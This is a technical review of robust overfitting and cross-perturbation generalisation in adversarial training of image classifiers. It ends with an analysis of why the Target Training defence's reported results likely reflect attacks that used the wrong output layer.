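The ImageNet figures come from models that another group released and that were then trained further. The final ℓ∞ figure is unstable (±8.87 points over the last five epochs).

In adversarial training, the last checkpoint can be much worse than the best one. In ordinary training, it is about as good as any, because practitioners routinely train large networks until they fit every training image and performance on test images usually keeps improving. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly during adversarial training did not prevent overfitting, and the networks' lowest error was higher. Wider networks had lower robust error, but the gap between the best and final checkpoints remained.

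### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to stop early, or equivalently to keep the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose the checkpoint. The ResNet-18 checkpoint they chose this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the one that did best on the test set.

None of the standard remedies for overfitting did as well as early stopping when training ran to the end. Two penalties on large weights finished with errors of 53.0% and 55.2%. Cutout, which masks part of each image, finished at 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, at 49.1%. The only clear improvement came from adding 500,000 originally unlabelled images, with labels from a standard classifier. This brought the error down to 40.2%, but only with early stopping, because the error varied widely from epoch to epoch.

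Early stopping also accounted for most of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack, had a published robust error of 43.4%, which looked like a large advance over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error was 50.6%, while PGD training with early stopping had an error of 43.2%. Comparisons of new defences with adversarial training therefore need to account for which checkpoint the baseline used, since this can change robust error by eight points on CIFAR-10.

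### Fixed and regenerated examples

PGD training has no fixed list of altered images for the network to memorise, although the phrase "overfitting to adversarial examples" suggests one. It attacks the current network at every step, so 200 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images produce 10 million adversarial examples, each aimed at the weaknesses the network has at that moment. If a trainer instead attacked each image once, before training, and reused the results, the network would only have to classify 50,000 extra points correctly, and a fresh attack could search for mistakes anywhere else within the perturbation budget.

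Those 10 million examples still surround the same 50,000 images, however. A network can learn the right label for the whole neighbourhood of each training image without learning anything that applies to new images. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, showed that networks have enough capacity to do this. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so there was nothing general to learn, and TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set. (Plain PGD training failed to converge on random labels, which they attribute to unstable gradients.)

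Regenerating the examples may even worsen overfitting late in training. *On robust overfitting* (2023) treats the examples produced at each stage as a separate dataset and finds that the later ones are harder to generalise from. The perturbations also become more dispersed as training goes on, which is a key factor in this difficulty according to the paper's theory. The evidence linking the difficulty to robust overfitting is correlational.

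### Hard examples, overconfident labels and too little data

Some training images seem to cause much more robust overfitting than others. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, ranks images by their average loss under attack throughout training. The hardest CIFAR-10 images include ambiguous and even mislabelled ones. Liu and colleagues then trained networks with PGD on 10,000 images at a time. Training on the easiest images produced no robust overfitting, training on a random selection produced some, and training on the hardest images produced so much that training failed. When they used the full training set, the network fitted easy images first. The loss on the hardest groups fell fastest late in training, while robust test error was rising.

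*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for memorisation by leaving images out of training. A network trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest training images, but one trained without those images scored 0% on them. Robust accuracy on easy images was high even when they were left out. Part of this difference follows from how Lee and colleagues chose the images, because if networks keep getting an image wrong during training, they would probably also get it wrong without having seen it.

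Their other experiments avoid this problem. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust test accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, although clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels made little difference to robust accuracy, so their correct labels had apparently contributed little to it.

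Researchers disagree somewhat about which images cause robust overfitting. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) found that training against a weak attack, which does not cause robust overfitting, involves mostly examples with a small loss. This is consistent with the idea that hard examples cause the overfitting. But Lee and colleagues describe the remedy from that line of work as preventing overfitting to small-loss examples.

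Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the one-hot labels normally used in training, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. If an image of a cat already looks a little like a dog, PGD can move it to a point where no classifier should be certain, but the network is still trained to call it a cat with certainty. It can only do so by memorising the image. Dong and colleagues found no robust overfitting at small budgets, where one-hot labels are more reasonable. (*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that it still occurs at 2/255 but is weaker.) They also found that the order of the training images by difficulty was similar for two networks with different random seeds, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

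Both findings fit the hard-example account equally well. A better test of the label account is to keep the hard images and soften what the network has to predict for them. Dong and colleagues did this by changing the training loss to

L(θ, x′, y) + w · ‖f(x′) − p‖²

where x′ is the attacked image, f(x′) is the network's predicted probabilities, p is a running average of its earlier predictions for that image, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The network can then stay uncertain about images it has always been uncertain about. Without the penalty, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 7.72 points between the best and final checkpoints, from 52.64% to 44.92%. With it, the fall was 0.96 points, from 55.79% to 54.83%.

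A third explanation is that the training set is too small. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier theoretical work showing that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple settings. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training was nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images. This explanation is compatible with the other two, since an image may be hard partly because the training set contains few others like it.

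### When a network cannot learn some examples

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, relate the number of hard images to the network's capacity. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong at their most robust epoch. There were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. They conclude that small networks cannot represent the features needed to classify these images robustly, and that the images are not simply corrupted. A larger network may also have started memorising training images by its most robust epoch, which would shrink the count.

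They then prove what such images can do in a simplified model, which makes the following assumptions:

- There are two classes, and each input consists of several patches. One patch carries a signal and the others contain random noise.
- In learnable examples the signal points in a direction u. In unlearnable ones it points in a direction v.
- The network has two layers and a cubic activation function, and a constraint on its weights makes it blind to v.
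- The number of input dimensions is very large, at least roughly the square of the number of training examples, and the signal is stronger than both the noise and the attack.
- Training regenerates the adversarial examples at every step, but the training attack alters only the signal patch. The test attack may alter the whole input.

If every training example is learnable, robust test error tends to zero. If even a few are unlearnable, the network reaches near-zero robust error on the training set, but its robust test error is at least 1/2 − o(1), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. With two classes, that is no better than guessing. The network fails on the test inputs even though they are all learnable and it did learn their signal.

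The proof follows training step by step. The network learns u first, after which the learnable examples have a low loss and hardly move the weights. The unlearnable examples still have a high loss, and because the network cannot detect v, it can lower that loss only by memorising the noise in their other patches. At test time, an attacker can add a little of the memorised noise to a new input and outweigh the signal.

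The theorem assumes that the training attack never touches the noise patches, whereas real PGD training perturbs every pixel. Its result therefore combines a sample gap with a failure against an attack stronger than the one used in training, so we can't tell from it how large the sample gap would be alone. The experiments on real images do not have this limitation. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones, the gap between robust accuracy on the training set and on the test set grew with the share replaced.

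Their theory also explains why more robust teachers often produce less robust students in adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match the probabilities that a robust teacher network gives. According to the theory, a teacher that is confident about images the student cannot learn forces the student to memorise them. Lee and Chung compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one across five distillation methods. Students of the confident teacher lost 7.23 points of robust accuracy on average between their best and final checkpoints and finished at 40.68% under AutoAttack. Students of the uncertain teacher lost 0.53 points and finished at 50.59%. This also supports the label account, because the uncertain teacher in effect supplies softer labels for the hardest images.

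### What the remedies achieve now

Lee and colleagues use label smoothing, which takes some probability away from the correct class and spreads it over the others, in proportion to each image's difficulty. On CIFAR-10, their method raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% under A³, an automated attack. Smoothing every label by the method's average amount gave only 51.99%. Combining the method with weight averaging gave 55.91%.

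Weight averaging alone delays robust overfitting but does not prevent it. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), averaging raised robust accuracy and kept it at that level for about 25 epochs. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) explains that a moving average gradually forgets older weights, so the averaged network eventually overfits too. *MEAT* (2024) reports that robust accuracy then falls as fast as it does without averaging. Pan's reset to averaged weights worked because catastrophic overfitting happens too quickly to affect the average much. Robust overfitting continues for dozens of epochs, long enough for overfitted weights to replace the earlier ones in the average. Averaging still helps when something else prevents the overfitting, as *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found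 with extra training images.

The largest gains come from generated images. A diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise, can supply millions of training images even when trained only on the original training set. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from their comparison. The last row adds their own method, which also trains the classifier's internal features to resemble those of the diffusion model.

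| Generated images | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 (a transformer) | 71.31% |
| 50 million, with matched features | ViT-B/2 | 72.03% |

The networks and training times differ, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to more data. In one comparison using a million generated images, changing only the length of training, from 400 to 800 epochs, raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 63.96%. The runs of Rice and colleagues, by contrast, got worse after little more than 100 epochs.

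It is less clear why generated images help so much. Huang and colleagues point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that image quality may matter less than people have assumed. If generated images are easier, part of the benefit may come from diluting the hard examples. Whatever the reason, adding them means the network trains on adversarial versions of many more images, yet it overfits less. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure to adversarial examples itself causes the overfitting.

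### Why ordinary training escapes

A network trained only on clean images does not have to fit the neighbourhood of each one, so hard images reduce its accuracy much less than they do in adversarial training. Lee and colleagues trained networks on either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images. With ordinary training, the hardest images gave a clean test accuracy of 77.60% and the easiest gave 78.46%. With adversarial training, the hardest gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, below the 10% expected from guessing, and the easiest gave 39.56%.

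An ordinary network also has almost no robustness to lose, so its robust accuracy cannot fall by eight points. Liu and colleagues found no severe robust overfitting in either ordinary or FGSM training, but considered neither kind of network truly robust. Robust accuracy that stays flat is therefore a good sign only if it is also high under a strong attack.

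## Training against one kind of perturbation and testing on others

Catastrophic and robust overfitting both appear when models are tested on the same kind of perturbation used in training. Attackers can also choose another norm, rotate the image or add artificial snow. Many researchers call the resulting failures overfitting too, but some come from a change of attack algorithm and others from a change in the type of perturbation.

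### Three attacks within one budget

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five networks to tell real faces from fake ones and attacked them with FGSM, four-step PGD and FPBA. FPBA attacks deepfake detectors by altering both an image's pixels and its frequency components. All three attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 9/255. For each defence, Serrano and colleagues trained the detector from scratch on 80% clean and 20% attacked images. The table shows how often attacks then fooled Xception, one of the five detectors, with the average over all five in brackets.

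| Training attack | Tested on FGSM | Tested on PGD | Tested on FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (71.7%) | (99.6%) | (85.8%) |
| FGSM | 0.05% (0.4%) | 53.8% (50.6%) | 35.9% (43.4%) |
| PGD | 7.0% (31.1%) | 0.3% (0.1%) | 10.9% (29.5%) |
| FPBA | 25.3% (32.1%) | 38.7% (52.3%) | 0.03% (1.4%) |

A detector that resisted every change of up to 9/255 would resist all three attacks. The failures off the table's diagonal are therefore failures to generalise from one attack to another within the same limit, although the table looks like a test of different perturbation types.

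For Xception, PGD training helps much more against FGSM than FGSM training helps against PGD. This is probably because FGSM's perturbations have a regular pattern that a detector can learn to recognise, while PGD's are more varied, so a detector that handles PGD has less left to learn to handle FGSM.

On average over the five detectors, however, most of the asymmetry arises because PGD was the stronger attack to begin with. FGSM training removed 49% of PGD's successes, and PGD training removed 57% of FGSM's. The asymmetry reverses for the SRM detector, where PGD succeeded on 7.9% of images after FGSM training and FGSM succeeded on 40.2% after PGD training.

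The near-zero error rates on the diagonal look like label leaking. After FGSM training, the detectors misclassified only 0.4% of FGSM-altered images on average. On clean images, they rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real face 94.9% of the time, whereas a detector with 0.4% error would do so more than 99% of the time. So they seem to have been more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, unless the attacked set excluded images they already misclassified.

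The test is easy for the retrained detectors, because Serrano and colleagues generated the attacks against the undefended detectors and never attacked the retrained ones directly. An attacker with access to the retrained Xception would probably succeed more often than the attacks in the table did.

Training on FGSM, PGD and FPBA examples together reduced the attacks' average success rate to 1.1%, but training on two of them did not reliably protect against the third. FPBA succeeded 29.5% of the time after training on PGD examples alone, and 35.7% of the time after FGSM examples were added. But training on both FGSM and FPBA examples reduced PGD's success rate to 29.7%, compared with more than 50% after training on either alone.

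On Celeb-DF-V2, a dataset not used in training, adversarial training no longer helped even against the attacks it had used. Undefended detectors were wrong on 53.0% of the attacked faces, and FGSM-trained detectors were wrong on 66.1%.

### Changing the type of perturbation

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, each against one of eight attacks at one of several budgets. Three were the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of all the changes. The other five warp the image, alter its JPEG-compressed form, or add fog, snow or striped Gabor noise.

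To compare such different attacks, they scored each network with

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc is the network's accuracy under attack A at a given budget. ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against A itself achieved at that budget, which provides the reference model needed for a fair threat gap. A score near 100 means the network is about as robust to A as one trained against A. The score covers six budgets because results at a single budget can be misleading. For example, an ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist warping at small budgets but failed at large ones.

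The table gives some of the results, with budgets on the 0–255 pixel scale. The last column gives the average score for the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2, none of which these networks had trained on.

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ | 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
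| ℓ∞ | 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 | 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2 | 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 8 and 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Adversarial training improved robustness to unseen attacks at every budget. But with ℓ∞ training, the score for unseen attacks peaked at a budget of 4 and then fell, while the ℓ∞ score kept rising up to 16. Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks "heavily fit" ℓ∞ distortions at the expense of generalisation. Lower clean accuracy cannot explain the whole drop, because the ℓ2-trained network with a budget of 4,800 had even lower clean accuracy and still scored 50.5.

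Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together was barely better than training on ℓ2 alone, though it took twice the computation. An earlier paper from the same group, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), found that training against warping sometimes reduced robustness to other perturbations.

### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Suppose there are two classes of images, and each image has one strong pixel and 100 weak ones. In class A, the strong pixel has a value of 1 and each weak pixel has a value of 0.1. In class B, the values are −1 and −0.1. A classifier can use as its feature either the strong pixel or the sum of the weak ones, which is 10 for class A and −10 for class B.

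An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can raise every weak pixel of a class B image from −0.1 to 0.1, which changes their sum from −10 to 10. It can only raise the strong pixel from −1 to −0.8. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the strong pixel of a class A image from 1 to −1, but can only reduce the sum of the weak pixels from 10 to 8. A classifier that uses the strong pixel therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker and fails against the ℓ1 attacker, and one that uses the sum does the opposite.

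No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks. Suppose an image's strong pixel is −1 and its weak pixels are all 0.1. The ℓ∞ attacker can produce this image from class B, and the ℓ1 attacker can produce the same image from class A, so one of them succeeds whichever label the classifier gives it. The same is true with the signs reversed.

The example simplifies a theorem from Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). In their version, the weak features are noisy and the strong one is sometimes wrong, but the average error is at least 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They prove a similar result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts.

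Networks do better on real images. The next table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. The attacks had budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2,000/255 for ℓ1, or combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels. The combined networks trained on whichever attack gave the higher loss for each image. The last column counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under both of the attacks it had trained on.

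| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Rotations and shifts | Both trained attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% | – |
| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | – |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | – | 82.5% | – |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |
| ℓ∞ and rotations | 69.6% | – | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Adding ℓ1 examples to ℓ∞ training raised ℓ1 accuracy by 46 points and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by only about five. This would be impossible if the two kinds of robustness had to conflict as they do in the theorem. At these budgets, the ℓ∞-trained network has poor ℓ1 accuracy mostly because it wasn't trained on ℓ1 perturbations.

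### Training on several attacks

Training on several attacks brings back the gap between training and test accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh report that their CIFAR-10 networks trained on combined attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training set. They suggest that the networks may have memorised images because they could not find features robust to both attacks.

On MNIST the problem was gradient masking. A network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together resisted all three on only 52.4% of images, while networks trained on a single attack resisted that attack on 71.8% to 91.1%. Most MNIST pixels are zero, and ℓ∞ training with a perturbation limit of 0.3 makes a network ignore pixel values below a threshold. An ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold, but PGD follows the gradient, which is zero below the threshold, so it does not find these changes. The combined network's training loss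 therefore stayed low because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training missed adversarial examples that gradient-free attacks could still find.

An attacker can also mix the kinds of perturbation a model was trained on. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation with a partial ℓ∞ perturbation, keeping the total within a shared limit, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. They also prove that mixing two norms gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier.

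More elaborate methods of training against several norms can help against entirely different perturbations. A 2023 rewrite of the unforeseen-adversaries paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, measures average accuracy under eight attacks, including ones that pixelate the image or overlay wood grain or coloured polygons. On CIFAR-10, a method that learns to generate noise for training against several norms averaged 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for ℓ∞ training.

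Defenders can also keep training on new attacks as they appear. Those attacks are then no longer unseen, so evaluators need attacks that appeared after the last update to measure how well the defence generalises.

### Low confidence on attacked images

Other remedies train on one kind of perturbation but change what the network learns from it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suspect that the labels cause the poor generalisation. Standard adversarial training makes a network predict the correct class with high confidence right up to the edge of the budget, and they argue that there is no sensible way to extend such confidence beyond it. Their method asks for less confidence as the perturbation grows. With K classes, the target probability for the correct class is

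λ + (1 − λ)/K, where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰

and the other classes share the rest equally. With ten classes, a perturbation of a tenth of the budget gives λ ≈ 0.35 and a target of about 41% for the correct class. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001, so all the classes have a target of about 10%.

At test time, the system rejects inputs on which the network's confidence is below a threshold. The threshold is low enough to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. The network trains only on ℓ∞ examples, in the hope that its low confidence on them will extend to other perturbations.

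The table gives error rates on attacked images that pass the threshold, so lower is better. The standard networks could also reject inputs.

| Attack | SVHN, standard | SVHN, low-confidence | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, low-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (seen) | 48.3% | 39.1% | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 87.1% | 53.1% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 99.5% | 29.0% | 98.3% | 52.2% |
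| ℓ1, 24 | 99.8% | 31.7% | 98.0% | 58.8% |

The method greatly improved robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, though, it did worse than standard training against the attack it trained on, and gave no protection against the same attack with twice the budget.

Its true error rates may also be higher. On SVHN, the best single attack caused 23.6% errors, and combining 84 runs of seven attacks raised the figure to 39.1%. After such a large increase, further runs would probably raise it again. For a standard network trained on half clean and half attacked images, the corresponding figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. An attacker also partly succeeds when the system rejects an altered image, because the system has still failed to classify it.

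### Perceptual distance and variation regularisation

Perceptual adversarial training widens the set of perturbations instead. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to train against every change that people would not notice. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they approximated it with a distance called LPIPS:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Here φ(x) lists an image classifier's internal activations on x, rescaled to balance the layers' contributions. Two images are close if their activations are similar at every layer. When Laidlaw and colleagues asked crowd workers whether pairs of images looked different, the answers correlated strongly with this distance (r = 0.94 for the best classifier). Training uses the usual min-max form, with the constraint d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

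They tested the method on ImageNet-100 with perturbation budgets that made the attacks about equally noticeable. The last column gives the share of images that the model classified correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
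| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, but its perturbations already covered most of what the ℓ2 and warping attacks exploit. Nearly all the images vulnerable to those attacks were also vulnerable to the strongest perceptual attack, which still reduced the network's accuracy to 2.4%.

The advantage shrinks when the test attacks make more visible changes. On the 100-class version of their benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues measured scores of 26.2% for perceptual training, 25.0% for ℓ2 training and 17.5% for ℓ∞ training. Attacks that overlay polygons or wood grain probably fall outside the perceptual set. Variation regularisation, which Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proposed in 2022, penalises variation in the network's higher-level features. Adding it raised the score to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from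 75.0% to 69.4%.

### Unseen perturbations without adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested manifold regularisation, a defence that encourages locally stable outputs without training on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it withstood all four of the ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring attacks on 21.2% of images. Networks trained on one of these attacks reached at most 4.6%, and the best network trained on all four reached 21.4%. Perceptual training, which uses a broader set of adversarial examples, reached 27.8%, with almost the same clean accuracy (71.6%, compared with 72.1% for manifold regularisation).

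Ordinary data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered images, helps less. Kang and colleagues found that the augmentation method AugMix raised a standard network's score for unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2, less than half of what ℓ2 training achieved. Augmentation can complement adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues measured 15.0% for the augmentation method PixMix, 37.3% for ℓ∞ training and 45.1% for the two together.

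DINOv2, a large network with no adversarial training, had the highest score among their ImageNet baselines, at 27.7%. A ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 attacks scored 13.9%, though it is a much smaller and older network. A large transformer trained on ℓ∞ attacks scored 25.8%, close to DINOv2.

But DINOv2's score may be too high. Under plain PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy, and stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced this to 0.0%. The same attacks reduced an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The benchmark's eight attacks also rely on PGD, so they may miss adversarial examples that stronger attacks would find.

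### Overfitting or a narrow specification

There is a reasonable objection to calling all of this overfitting. If a trainer asks for robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and gets it, a failure on rotated images shows that the trainer asked for too little. On this view, the specification is narrow and the network has learned it properly. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about robustness to other perturbation types:

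| Change in training | Overfitting predicts | Narrow specification predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More images, same perturbations | Large improvement | Little improvement |
| Longer training, same budget | An eventual fall | A plateau |
| More types of perturbation | Improvement on new types generally | Improvement mainly on types close to the added ones |
| No adversarial examples | The problem disappears | The problem remains unless the defence covers the new type in some other way |

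The deepfake detectors fit the description of overfitting, because all three attacks were limited to changes of up to 9/255. A detector that had learned to resist all changes within that limit should not fail when the attack algorithm changes.

The evidence on changes of perturbation type is mixed. Tramèr and Boneh's results suggest that the problem is a narrow training specification, since adding the missing perturbation to training restored most of the missing robustness. The success of perceptual training against attacks that its perturbation set largely covers also supports this explanation.

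More data also seems to help, which suggests that a narrow specification is not the whole problem. For networks of the same type trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Kaufmann and colleagues measured 37.3% accuracy under unseen attacks when the training data was CIFAR-10 and 51.5% when it was 50 million generated images. The training procedures may have differed in other ways. Extra images also improve robustness to the trained attack, so the gap between accuracy under trained and unseen attacks may not have narrowed.

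Kang and colleagues found falling scores with large ℓ∞ budgets. This looks like overfitting, but a larger budget also changes which perturbations the network is trained to resist. The network may learn features that withstand large ℓ∞ changes but are fragile in other ways, as in the strong-pixel example. To separate the two explanations, one could keep the budget fixed and measure robustness to other perturbations as training continues.

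If the conflict between features causes the problem, removing adversarial examples from training will not solve it. The argument about the strong and weak pixels applies to every classifier, however it was trained, so a defence trained without adversarial examples would involve the same choice between the two features.

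## Target Training and the symmetry defence

A defence trained without adversarial examples needs another source of robustness, and Lindqvist has looked for one in how attacks work. Target Training gives an attack a harmless way to succeed, and the symmetry defence transforms the image after the attacker has finished with it. Both scored well in most of Lindqvist's own tests, but the details of those tests suggest that the attacks often failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

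### Attacks with and without a budget

Target Training relies on a distinction between two kinds of attack. FGSM and PGD have a fixed budget, and raise the loss as far as they can within it. Other attacks have no budget and look for the smallest change that alters the label. The best known is CW-ℓ2, named after Carlini and Wagner, which solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max( Z_y(x + δ) − max_{i≠y} Z_i(x + δ) + κ, 0 )

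Z_i is the network's raw score for class i, y is the original label, and c sets the balance between the two terms. With κ = 0, the second term becomes zero as soon as another label scores higher than y, and from then on the attack only shrinks the change. With κ = 40, the other label's score must be higher by 40, which takes a larger change, so Lindqvist groups this version with the fixed-budget attacks. DeepFool also minimises the change. It treats the network as linear near the image, steps towards the closest boundary and repeats.

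Accuracy is a sensible measure for an attack with a fixed budget, but CW-ℓ2 has no limit on how much it can change an input. A working CW-ℓ2 attack should bring any classifier's accuracy close to 0%, so high accuracy means that the attack failed. The useful measurement is how large the changes had to be to fool the classifier.

### Two labels for every image

Against attacks that minimise the change, Target Training needs no adversarial examples. For a dataset with k classes, Lindqvist gives the network 2k outputs and repeats three steps:

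1. Take a batch of images with their labels y.
2. Add a second copy of the same images, with the labels y + k.
3. Take one ordinary training step on the doubled batch.

On CIFAR-10, every aeroplane image therefore appears once with label 0 and once with label 10. At test time, a final layer without weights adds the 20 probabilities in pairs, s_i + s_{i+k}, giving one probability for each of the ten classes.

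Lindqvist reasons that such an attack searches for the nearest point with a different label. The duplicate has a different label and is at distance zero, so the attack should end there, and the summing layer then restores the correct class. Fixed-budget attacks don't search for the nearest point, so for these Lindqvist replaces the duplicates with adversarial examples from the same attack, labelled y + k. This requires the defender to know the attack in advance, which is Lindqvist's main objection to adversarial training.

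The training loss shows what the duplicates do. Averaged over the two copies, the loss for one image is

−½ log s_y − ½ log s_{y+k} = −log S − ½ log( r(1 − r) )

where S = s_y + s_{y+k} is the total probability of the correct class and r = s_y / S is the first label's share of it. The term −log S is the ordinary loss of a ten-class network. The other term depends only on how the two labels share the probability, and is smallest when they share it equally. Nothing here rewards the summed output for being robust. The duplicates only push the two labels towards a tie.

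An attack that uses the 20 separate outputs can succeed by breaking this tie. Lindqvist's *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020), which describes an earlier version of the method, lists the outputs for ten CIFAR-10 images before and after CW-ℓ2. For the aeroplane, the attack changed the probability of label 0 from 0.405 to 0.491 and that of label 10 from 0.583 to 0.486. This met the attack's goal of changing the leading label, but only lowered the total for "aeroplane" from 0.988 to 0.977. The two leading labels swapped places in all ten images.

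PGD can fail in the same way. When it uses the 20 outputs, it raises −log s_y, which it can do without limit by moving probability from label y to label y + k. With the summed output, it has to raise −log S, which requires moving probability to a different class.

### Which output the attacks used

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results from the 2021 paper. The undefended network classified 84.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 86.7% for Target Training with duplicates. The last column gives results for what Lindqvist calls an adaptive attack, which removes the summing layer, attacks the 20 outputs, and tests the resulting images on the full network.

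| Attack | Adversarial examples in Target Training | Undefended | Adversarial training | Target Training | Target Training, 20 outputs attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-ℓ2, κ = 0 | No | 8.5% | 22.8% | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| DeepFool | No | 8.6% | 24.0% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| CW-ℓ∞ | No | 23.6% | 21.4% | 21.3% | 84.2% |
| CW-ℓ2, κ = 40 | Yes | 7.9% | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| PGD | Yes | 10.9% | 76.2% | 7.1% | 76.3% |
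| FGSM | Yes | 17.6% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 72.1% |

The adaptive attack is much weaker than the ordinary one for CW-ℓ∞ and PGD. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the adaptive version of PGD is a poor test of the network's robustness.

Lindqvist does not say which output the ordinary attacks used, but the results suggest that three of them used the 20 outputs that feed the summing layer. Lindqvist ran these three, both CW-ℓ2 attacks and DeepFool, with the CleverHans software library, and the other three with ART. The CleverHans attacks gave practically the same accuracy with and without the summing layer, as they would if they had used the 20 outputs both times. An error message in a programming-forum thread, *How to apply a Cleverhans attack*, shows CleverHans searching a network for its softmax layer, which in Target Training is the layer with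 20 outputs. If it did the same in Lindqvist's experiments, the scores of 84.8% and 86.6% come from attacks that never used the summed output. Rerunning CW-ℓ2 on the ten summed probabilities would test this inference.

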